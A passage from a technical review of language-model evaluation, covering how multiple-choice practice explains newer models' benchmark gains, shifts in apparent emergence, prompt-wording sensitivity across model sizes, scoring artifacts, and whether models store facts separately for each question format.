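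The study covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. Their examples include StableLM 2 and OLMo 1.7, which Gu and colleagues list as OLMo-7B-0424. OLMo 1.7's training included instruction data, which may explain why it does so much better with letters than the earlier OLMo-7B. Moving the dividing date by a few months did not change the findings.

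The researchers tested all the models on MMLU in letter format and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + a × max(0, log C − e) + θ × new

Here C is the training compute, estimated as 6ND, and *new* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. Accuracy stays at chance until log C reaches e, then rises linearly with log C. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

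The researchers then gave every model the same further training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The models trained on these three times, which took very little compute compared with their original training. Afterwards the newer models' lead was half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, and many of them had risen well above chance.

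#### Is it practice or knowledge?

The further training might have taught the older models facts that the newer ones already knew. To test this, the researchers changed only the format. They rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which usually appear in cloze format, in the letter format of MMLU, and ran MMLU as a cloze test. The table shows the estimated difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

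| Benchmark | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The older and newer models did about equally well on all three benchmarks in cloze format, but the newer models did far better on the same questions when they had to answer with a letter. The newer models therefore seem to be better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more. Memorized test questions probably don't explain the gap, since they should have helped in cloze format too.

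The researchers used the same practice questions for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as for MMLU. HellaSwag items have little in common with exam questions except the layout, yet the gap also closed on HellaSwag, which suggests that the models learned a general skill at using answer letters.

In another check, the researchers used only older models and gave some copies one round of practice. The practiced copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer models. When the researchers then gave both groups further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

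The case is weaker for GSM8K, because the study has no cloze version of it and training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model some mathematics. The results show that newer models lead on GSM8K largely because of this kind of training, but do not show how much of the training improved their reasoning rather than only teaching them what an answer should look like.

#### What remains after equal practice

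Equal practice also changes how model families compare. Before the practice, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so there was no sign that larger Pythia models knew more than smaller ones. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in its training data, looked better than both Llama 2 and Pythia. After the practice, all three families followed similar trends, and none was clearly better than the others at the same compute.

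Once all the models have practiced the format, compute alone predicts MMLU scores very well, explaining about 99% of the variation without separate terms for N and D. The researchers give the example of Llama 3 8B, which closely matches Llama 2 70B after training with a similar amount of compute. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but was trained on much more text. Among these models, text can evidently replace parameters to a large extent. This is consistent with the lower limit that L(N, D) sets on a small model's loss, because a model may still be far above that limit.

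### The point of emergence moves

On MMLU with letters, small models stay at chance and larger ones suddenly improve. Researchers call this *emergence*, where an ability seems absent below some scale and appears quickly above it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked whether practice would change that scale. They tested the older models several times during the further training. At each stage, they estimated the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against log compute and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains.

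| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The point of emergence fell by a factor of more than 20, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The full set of 100,000 practice examples contains about 30 million tokens, so 64,000 examples come to roughly 19 million, less than 0.01% of the Pythia models' training text. That is too little to have given the 410M model the knowledge of the 6.9B model. The smaller model must already have contained some of the answers, and the practice allowed it to produce them.

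The sudden rise on MMLU therefore depends on how much the models have trained on multiple-choice questions, and is not a fixed property of the benchmark or of the models' size. The rise was still sharp when the researchers used the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Others had suggested that emergence comes from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, and that a measure which gives partial credit would remove it. In cloze format, scores rose smoothly even with right-or-wrong scoring.

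These results also support the second prediction from Huang and colleagues' work. Letter questions are scattered among millions of other passages in ordinary text, but the practice set contains only letter questions, so other tasks cannot erase what the model learns. The support is indirect, because nobody in this study measured interference, and the models may have failed at letter questions before practice for other reasons.

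### Practice in one format does not cover the others

Two studies suggest that when a developer adds a great deal of multiple-choice practice to a model's training, much of the benefit does not carry over to other question formats.

In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) trained StableLM2-1.6B further on about 197 billion tokens, mostly Arabic, and tracked its progress on ArabicMMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions. Its cloze score rose steadily, but it could not follow the task in letter format, so the letter scores alone would not have shown its progress in Arabic. The original StableLM2-1.6B reaches 40% with letters on the English MMLU. Its ability to answer with letters may not have carried over to Arabic questions, or the model may have lost it during the further training.

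The developers then turned the base model into a chat model, using 680,000 instructions and dialogues. Another language model had written some of these as multiple-choice questions, mostly with options labelled A to D. The chat model had the second-highest letter score among the small models compared, behind a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The format again affected the ranking strongly, since with cloze the Qwen2 base model scored only 30.5% on ArabicMMLU, compared with 41.1% for the Arabic base model.

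In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how far practice helps. They had language models rewrite each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open-ended question. Every version came in three wordings, and a model had to answer at least two of the three correctly to pass in that format. The training and test questions did not overlap.

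One group of models trained on all four formats, and a second trained only on multiple choice. A third trained on all four formats for a random 30% of the questions and only on multiple choice for the rest. The second and third groups trained on the same number of examples, so any difference between them must come from the kind of examples. The table shows the share of test questions that each model answered correctly in at least one format and the share it answered correctly in all four.

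| Model | Further training | At least one format | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| GLM4-9B | Four formats for 30% of questions | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| GLM4-9B | Four formats for all questions | 92.2% | 19.6% |
| GLM4-32B | None | 89.9% | 26.0% |
| GLM4-32B | Four formats for all questions | 93.3% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.1% | 6.7% |
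| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice only | 75.0% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four formats for all questions | 90.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 74.0% | 15.3% |

Training GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions raised its multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2%. But its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 24.8% to 22.6%, and the number of questions it answered correctly in all four formats did not rise. Training on a mix of formats raised scores in every format. For GLM4-9B, training on just 30% of the questions in four formats produced more than half the consistency gain of the full set.

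The figures for "at least one format" are a poor measure of knowledge, because lucky guesses at true-or-false and multiple-choice questions inflate them. The figures for all four formats are a better measure, because a guess will rarely fill a gap or answer an open question correctly.

Size still helps, as GLM4-32B without any further training is more consistent than GLM4-9B after the full set of practice. The smaller Llama model comes closer to the larger one after practice, at 13.4% compared with 15.3%. However, the larger models also have more knowledge, and a model can pass in all four formats only if it has learned the answer, so these figures reflect both knowledge and the ability to handle formats.

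It is also uncertain how far the benefit extends beyond this kind of question. On BIG-Bench Hard, which the researchers had not used for practice, training on all four formats raised GLM4-9B's score on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%, while practice on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller. Liu and colleagues added the practice material after the original training, so their results do not show what would happen if a developer spread it through trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues' account suggests that small models would then retain less of it.

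### What a controlled grid would show

To separate the effect of model size (N) from that of the amount of training text (D), researchers could train models of several sizes, each on several amounts of text, and keep everything else the same. Testing every model in a less demanding and a more demanding format would then give the demand gap, the difference in performance between the two formats, for each combination of N and D.

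The way to vary D with the least compute is to save copies of one model during training, as Hu and Frank did with OLMo 7B. But a copy from the middle of a run may do worse than a finished model that trained on the same amount of text, because it has not been through the last phase of training. In that phase, developers usually reduce the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each adjustment. For StableLM 2, Bellagente and colleagues lowered it to zero over the last 670 billion tokens, a third of the run. Alyafeai and colleagues compared two schedules for their Arabic model and got better benchmark scores when this phase started early than when it started late. For a clean comparison, each cell needs its own complete training run.

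The most useful cells to compare would be those with the same loss. In the table of invented numbers at the start of this section, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 0.3 trillion both have a loss of 2.20. If they also had the same demand gap, then size and text would affect the gap only by changing how well a model predicts text overall. If the smaller model had a larger gap, despite similar scores in the easier format, then size would also help with formats in some other way, such as the reduced interference that Huang and colleagues describe.

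The rows of the grid would show whether more training text can make up for smaller model size. If a small model's gap shrank steadily as D grew, the model would only have needed longer training. If the gap levelled off while larger models continued to improve, that would suggest a limit set by size, at least for that mixture of text.

The grid should also vary the training mixture as a third dimension. Researchers could build the same grid with no lettered questions in the training text, then with 0.01% and 1%. If frequency can replace size, as in the worked example with 1/i², a larger share of lettered questions should allow smaller models to use letters. The results for StableLM2-1.6B suggest this, as do Lee and colleagues' results for the smallest Qwen3 model. A grid with one fixed mixture could give a precise size at which letters start to work, but that size might be wrong for every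 model trained on a different mixture.

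## Wording and layout: does sensitivity fall as models grow?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a score when only the wording or layout of a prompt changes, and it needs different measures from the demand gap. Researchers can predict the sign of a demand gap in advance, because one format should be easier than the other. A sensitivity test compares variants that are intended to be equally demanding, so its result is the spread of their scores, which can't be negative. Chance errors can raise or lower a measured demand gap, but they tend to make a spread look wider than it is.

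Evidence is mixed on whether larger models, which may handle demanding formats better, also cope better with changes of wording. This is partly because researchers measure sensitivity in different ways.

### Range, standard deviation and agreement

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the range, the score with the best prompt minus the score with the worst. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls it the *spread*. The standard deviation uses all the scores and gives their typical distance from the average. Agreement measures consistency on individual questions. In its strictest form, it is the share of questions that a model gets right with every prompt or wrong with every prompt.

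The next table shows invented scores for three models on the same 100 questions. In this example, models A and B still get every question right that they got right with a worse prompt. Model C gets 30 questions wrong with each prompt, but never gets the same question wrong with more than one prompt.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Range | Standard deviation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
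| A | 60% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 8.2 points | 80% |
| B | 62% | 62% | 80% | 18 points | 8.5 points | 82% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Model A is the most sensitive by range, B by standard deviation and C by agreement. C's average score is reliable for ranking models, but its answer to a single question probably depends on the wording.

The measures can also lead to different conclusions about real models. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on MMLU with 30 different characters separating the worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@", a difference of 45.6 points. The standard deviation was only 8.8 points, and by a rough calculation the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o seems to have had trouble mostly with that one character,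 which makes it look extremely fragile when sensitivity is measured by range.

The range also depends on how many prompts the tester tries, because each new one can produce a new best or worst score. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 layouts instead of 10 would widen the range by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks.

### Llama-2: large spreads at every size

Sclar and colleagues used a set of rules to vary the capital letters, spaces, punctuation and option labels in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, while keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. One task was to identify whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on that task from 4.3% to 82.6%.

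The spread between layouts reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across models and tasks was 7.5 points with ten layouts per task. LLaMA-2-70B also had large spreads, and the choice of layout could reverse which of the two models scored higher. When one led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points with another.

In a separate search through 320 layouts, the 70B model had a median spread of 17.1 points. This figure can't be compared with the 7.5 points from ten layouts, so it isn't evidence that sensitivity grows with size.

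Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, varied the wording of users' requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, then estimated the probability that each answer was better than its own. The researchers computed the standard deviation of these probabilities across the eleven versions of each request, then averaged it over the requests. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these averages.

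| Llama-2-chat model | Average score | Standard deviation | Divided by the average score | Divided by the largest possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.195 | 0.133 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 13B | 0.240 | 0.163 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 70B | 0.292 | 0.156 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models were no more robust, and the raw standard deviation rose from 0.133 to 0.156. But the scores also rose, and low scores have less room to vary. Relative to the average score, the deviation fell. The last column uses the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m, which is √(m(1 − m)). Relative to that maximum, the smallest and largest models were about equally sensitive. Sensitivity therefore rose, fell or stayed about the same depending on the scale, and the data don't show which scale is right.

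Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45.5 points between the 70B model's best and worst performance. They picked the best and worst wording separately for each request, so the gap is much larger than any two fixed styles of prompting would produce.

### Comparisons within newer families

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 allow direct comparison of model sizes within a family. Su and colleagues changed the separator between worked examples. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) used 48 layouts for multiple-choice questions about images, combining four sets of option labels, four styles of punctuation around the labels and three separators between the options. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made many kinds of changes to six text benchmarks, from typos to full paraphrases.

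The table gives ranges in percentage points. Because the studies tried different variants, the figures are comparable only within a row.

| What changed | Family | Parameters (billions) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator between examples, CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 29.1, 40 |
| Option layout, image questions | Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32 | 9.1, 2.7 |
| Option layout, image questions | Gemma 3 | 4, 27 | 3.9, 5.9 |
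| Average over four kinds of change | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 12.7, 6.9 |
| Average over four kinds of change | Qwen3 | 4, 8, 32 | 4.7, 6.7, 3.6 |

The largest model has the smallest range in three of the five rows and the widest in the other two. Llama 3.1 appears on both sides, so even within one family the trend depends on what changes. (Rosenthal and colleagues' text gives 7.1 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, but the lowest and highest scores they list, 72.65% and 81.71%, are 9.1 points apart.)

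Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU when Su and colleagues stated in the prompt which character separated the examples. This suggests that the model had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began, a problem that can occur regardless of how much knowledge a model has.

Scale doesn't eliminate sensitivity to wording and layout, and Romanou and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that scale solves the problem. But the larger Llama 3.1 model is only about half as sensitive as the smaller one. Nearly half of that improvement comes from lower sensitivity to padding, such as stray quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt, and most of the rest from lower sensitivity to added text, such as personas and emotional phrases. The range fell from 21.6 to 10.5 points for padding and from 16.6 to 7.5 for added text, but only from 9.4 to 7.1 for typos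 and spacing errors. Padding also explains why Qwen3 has its widest range at 8 billion parameters.

The typos don't quite fit the definition of prompt sensitivity, because a misspelled question keeps its meaning but is harder to read. Their effect is closer to a small demand gap. For nearly every model, the range across these word-level changes equaled or almost equaled the drop from the clean prompt to the worst variant, so the clean prompt was nearly always the best. Paraphrases, which better fit the idea of equally demanding prompts, produced average ranges of only 0.4 to 5.7 points.

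*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on models that answer questions about images and videos. The table shows how much accuracy models in the InternVL2.5 family lose when the tester departs from the simplest prompt. Each figure is the score with that prompt minus the average over all prompts, in percentage points. The average leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the scores.

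| Benchmark | 1B | 8B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (single images) | 6.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions with images) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MVBench (videos) | 2.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Nearly all the improvement comes between 1 and 8 billion parameters. A similar early improvement could have gone undetected in the other studies, because their smallest models have at least 4 billion parameters.

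In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) asked nine open models for advice or a judgment, using eight prompts per situation, and recorded whether each answer simply sided with the user. For each situation, they calculated the share of prompt pairs that led to different results. The only 70B model was the most stable on average, but the 7B to 14B models varied widely in stability. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Some of their prompts also add a plea for reassurance or an instruction to judge independently, so a change in the answer isn't always a mistake.

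There is also some older evidence for an effect of size. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a study that introduced a measure called PromptSensiScore and found larger models comparatively robust.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025. The average range was 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The open Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters fell between them at 3.6, so these much more capable models were not clearly more robust. Typos and spacing errors lowered scores by up to 6.5 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning made it more accurate but barely more robust. The average drop from the most harmful word-level changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

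Reasoning models look much steadier when only the instructions change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of them on questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a bare request, a description of an expert tutor with a method to follow, and a demand for a single letter as the answer. All eight models reasoned before answering in every case.

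| Model | Scores with the three prompts, 1,037 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8%, 98.6%, 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9%, 98.0%, 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2%, 93.3%, 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7%, 57.9%, 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2%, 61.7%, 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference between prompts. Ku could also show that any difference was smaller than two points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but not for the two small models. This doesn't show that the small models are more sensitive, because scores near 60% are less precise than scores near 98%. With 1,037 questions, the standard errors are about 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. The top models also scored too high for a better prompt to raise their scores much.

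In a short test, noise can look like sensitivity to wording. On 77 questions in the same study, the 8B model scored 53.2% with the bare request and 70.1% with the demand for a single letter. This 17-point difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

More recent models also seem stable under paraphrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased prompts to test what four models choose to attend to first in a described situation, and found no statistically reliable shift in their average behavior. Two judge models had already screened out paraphrases that might have changed the meaning. As with model C, a stable average could still hide changes in individual answers.

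### Marking errors that look like sensitivity

A new prompt can change how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer itself. If option B is iron and the model writes "The answer is iron", a marking program that looks for "B" records a mistake. A study that relies on such a program will attribute these scoring errors to the model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompts per benchmark and marked the answers in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, when they compared the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under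 the judge, but twelve scores with such a small deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

The two methods differ in what they mark as well as how strictly they mark it. The first uses the probabilities of the options, while the second lets the model write freely, so part of the difference in results may be a demand gap. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, provides a cleaner test because both methods mark written answers. The conventional program for MATH recognized equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. A fixed rule can therefore work well if it accounts for the different ways of writing an answer.

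Sclar and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect. A single change of layout shifted accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the model's text had to begin with the expected answer, and in 11% of cases when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers instead.

Using a language model as a judge adds another source of error, because the judge has a prompt too. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that researchers need to measure the judge's sensitivity before relying on the judge. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), minor changes to a judge's instructions can shift its measured alignment by 1 to 5 percentage points. This is probably a small problem for Hua and colleagues, who kept the judge's prompt nearly constant. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with a second judge and got almost the same scores.

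Their human check suggests that real sensitivity may be greater than they concluded. For each of six benchmarks, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. Correctness was the same under every prompt for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Better marking made the average scores stable, but the models still answered some questions correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another.

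Marking errors can't explain every result. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their marking program by hand and found that it picked out the intended letter in over 99% of answers from GPT-4o and the largest InternVL2.5 model. They didn't report such a check for the smallest model, where errors would most affect a comparison of sizes.

### What varies besides size

Some differences between families come from the *tokenizer*, the software that splits the prompt into tokens. Some tokenizers turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", but the model is still supposed to answer with the token "A", which never appeared among the options. Where this happened, Rosenthal and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 18 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 were unaffected. Gemma 3's tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, and Gemma 3 varied least of all the families in the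 study. This may partly explain why the small Gemma 3 model has such a narrow range. The range may also be narrow because the model averages only 34% and so has few right answers to lose.

Training on instructions can lower sensitivity by exposing a model to many ways of asking for the same thing, but it can also raise sensitivity by teaching the model to act on what the prompt says. Ismithdeen and colleagues found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive than the open models, and attribute this to more thorough instruction training. One of their prompts, which tells the model to act as a careless student who misreads questions, cut the commercial models' accuracy by about half. A model that ignored this prompt would look more robust, but only because it was worse at following instructions.

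Further training can also make a model less sensitive to wording without making it larger. In experiments with four models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that different phrasings of the same task often pull a model's parameters in opposite directions during training. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, so some cancel out. Sadrieh's methods resolve the conflicts before updating the model, which nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the particular combination of prompt and example. A prompt that hurt on one question therefore often helped on another, which helps explain why average scores can look stable.

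The effect of size may also depend on where in the prompt a change occurs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far different changes moved a model's hidden state. In newer families such as Qwen1.5, small models reacted more to changes late in the prompt, while larger ones reacted more to changes near the start. Pythia and GPT-2 did not show this pattern. In most cases typos moved the hidden state more than paraphrases did, just as they affected accuracy more in Romanou and colleagues' tests.

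Finally, some measures can make a strong model look fragile simply because it makes few mistakes. Romanou and colleagues record each answer as 0 or 1 and divide the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

Their *brittleness* score is the share of the total variance that comes from prompts. If a model gets 96% of questions right with every prompt and the other 4% right with half of the prompts, its brittleness is about 51%. A weaker model that gets 50% always right, 30% always wrong and 20% right half the time has a brittleness of about 21%, although the prompt affects five times as many questions. Larger models could therefore be changing fewer of their answers even though prompts account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, large and small.

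Size alone is a weak predictor of robustness to wording. Models of about one billion parameters may well be more fragile than larger ones, although the direct evidence comes from a single family. Above roughly 8 billion, the family, the training and the particular change seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The evidence for a trend with size is much weaker here than for the demand gap in English grammar, where several families show the same decline. Testers who need to know how robust a model is have to measure it, using several prompts, reliable marking and enough questions to tell a real difference from noise.

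## Whether one hidden ability lies behind the different scores

A demand gap reveals hidden ability only if both formats draw on the same ability. Suppose a language model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" but picks "Hanoi" in a multiple-choice question on the same fact. It may know the capital but have trouble with the options. Or it may have learned only how one common sentence continues, in which case the multiple-choice test misses very little ability.

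### Following facts through six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for a store of facts shared across formats. A database holds a country's capital in one place, so every query about it gets the same answer. If a language model works like this, a fact it can give in one format should be available in every other format it can handle.

The researchers followed 230 facts through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The facts cover capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks stand, the cities where companies are headquartered and the instruments musicians play. The researchers tested 105 saved copies of the model, using ten wordings per format. Of these copies, 100 came from the main training stage, which lasted about 1.4 million steps.

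The score for each fact was the probability of the right answer, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1. A fact counted as known in a format once its average score over the ten wordings passed 0.6, which is a raw probability of 0.70 when there are four options. The model counted as competent in a format once it knew a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | Example | Model competent at step | Facts that appeared on time |
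|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The same sentence with a gap, after an instruction | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The question with four numbered options | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negated multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?" with two options | 868,000 | 41.9% |
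| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | Final stage of base training | 65.3% |

A fact counted as on time in a format if the model could give it as soon as it was competent in that format and knew the fact in another format. For example, if the model first completes the sentence about a capital at step 200,000, it should also answer the open question by then, because it has been competent at open questions since step 85,000. It should answer the negated question by step 868,000, when it becomes competent at negated questions.

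Some cases could not test this prediction, such as the format in which a fact appeared first. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format, the fact appeared late or never. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%, so the larger model was no more consistent. With a stricter cutoff of 0.8, however, the figures were 49.2% for the smaller model and 33.5% for the larger one, so it is unclear from these results whether size improves consistency.

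A single store could still produce many of these delays if knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose each fact has a strength that grows during training, and the model needs a strength of 3 to give the fact in a completion and 5 to give it in answer to an open question. At a strength of 4, the model would give the fact only in the completion. Elhelo and colleagues would count this difference as evidence against a shared store, even though both formats draw on the same strength. Such cases are likely, because three quarters of the facts can still be too weak for a format when the model first counts as competent in it.

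### Fact plus format

The researchers' statistical test allows for knowledge that comes in degrees. It starts from an additive model:

log probability of the right answer = average + fact effect + format effect + noise

Under this model, each format multiplies every fact's probability by the same factor. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 as a completion and 0.4 as the answer to an open question, a fact with a probability of 0.6 as a completion should have a probability of 0.3 as the answer to an open question. If that probability is consistently 0.55 instead, the fact and the format interact. The noise is the variation between wordings of the same fact in the same format.

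| Stage of training | Format | Fact | Interaction | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of the main stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| End of base training | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

The table shows how much of the variance the fact, the format and their interaction each explained in the 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the format explained far more than the fact. In the final model, the average difference between formats had nearly vanished, but particular facts were still easier to retrieve in particular formats. The additive model, which omits this interaction, failed at every checkpoint. But the fact effect in the final model was larger than the interaction, so the result for a fact in one format still helps a good deal in predicting its results in the others.

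These are shares of a changing total, so the rise from 4% to 23% does not show that the interaction grew in absolute terms. Its size also depends on the scale of measurement. After the adjustment for chance, a probability of 0.26 among four options becomes 0.013, which has a logarithm of −4.3. A probability of exactly 0.25 becomes zero, and because the researchers added 0.0000001 before taking logarithms, its logarithm is −16. A difference of one percentage point can therefore become a difference of about 12 on the logarithmic scale. The adjustment did not create the interaction, however, because the interaction explained 41% of the variance in the final model when the probabilities were not adjusted.

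Under the k and s model, this kind of interaction suggests that s, the chance of handling the format, varies from fact to fact.

### Switching off one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for separate parts inside four instruction-tuned models, two from the Olmo 2 family and two from Gemma 2, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and format, they trained a *mask*, a set of components to switch off, chosen from the attention heads and the neurons (the individual units in the other main part of each layer). The training favored masks that switched off few components and ruined the model's performance on that fact in that format. It penalized any effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

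The masks also had to pass a test in the opposite direction. The researchers replaced the country's name in a prompt with meaningless letters, so the model could no longer answer. They then restored the original activity of only the selected parts and checked whether the answer came back.

For official languages in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Restoring them recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. The researchers measured these results on wordings they had kept out of the mask training. They had also prevented masks for the same fact from sharing any parts. When they lifted this rule, two masks shared an average of only about 5% of the neurons in either.

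Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep a separate encoding of a fact for each format, because the masks had neither of the effects expected if a model had one store of facts and a separate reader for each format. In such a model, damage to a stored fact should remove it from all formats, and damage to a reader should affect every fact in that format.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Training penalized masks for harming other formats, so the search would have avoided any parameters that the formats share. The experiment shows that some parts of the model are specific to one fact in one format, but the formats could still share other parts. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, restoring the fill-in-the-blank parts for official languages also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, which suggests that the two formats share some parts.

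The study covers only simple facts that link two things, such as a country and its capital. The masks also required facts that a model already recalled reliably in every format, so they reveal little about the case that matters most for small models, where a model can recall a fact in one format but not in another. A mask can also find just one of several copies of a fact, and Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many there are.

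The researchers reused the masks to study step-by-step reasoning before an answer. In tests on landmarks with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, switching off the parameters for the format being tested lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy after reasoning by only 12% to 30%. When they instead switched off the parameters for another format, choosing the one that did the most damage, direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, but accuracy after reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to draw on parameters for other formats. A model might write "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" before choosing an option, and so use what it learned for completing sentences.

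Some of this difference may come from how the researchers made the masks. They trained the masks to damage one kind of direct answer and spare the others, but not to spare written reasoning.

### When a less demanding test overstates ability

Multiple-choice results are a poor guide to whether a model can produce a fact. When Elhelo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had learned a fact in either multiple-choice format, the fact appeared on time in other formats, excluding true-or-false statements, in only 3% to 42% of cases. For facts it had learned in one of the three formats that require producing the answer, the range was 40% to 90%.

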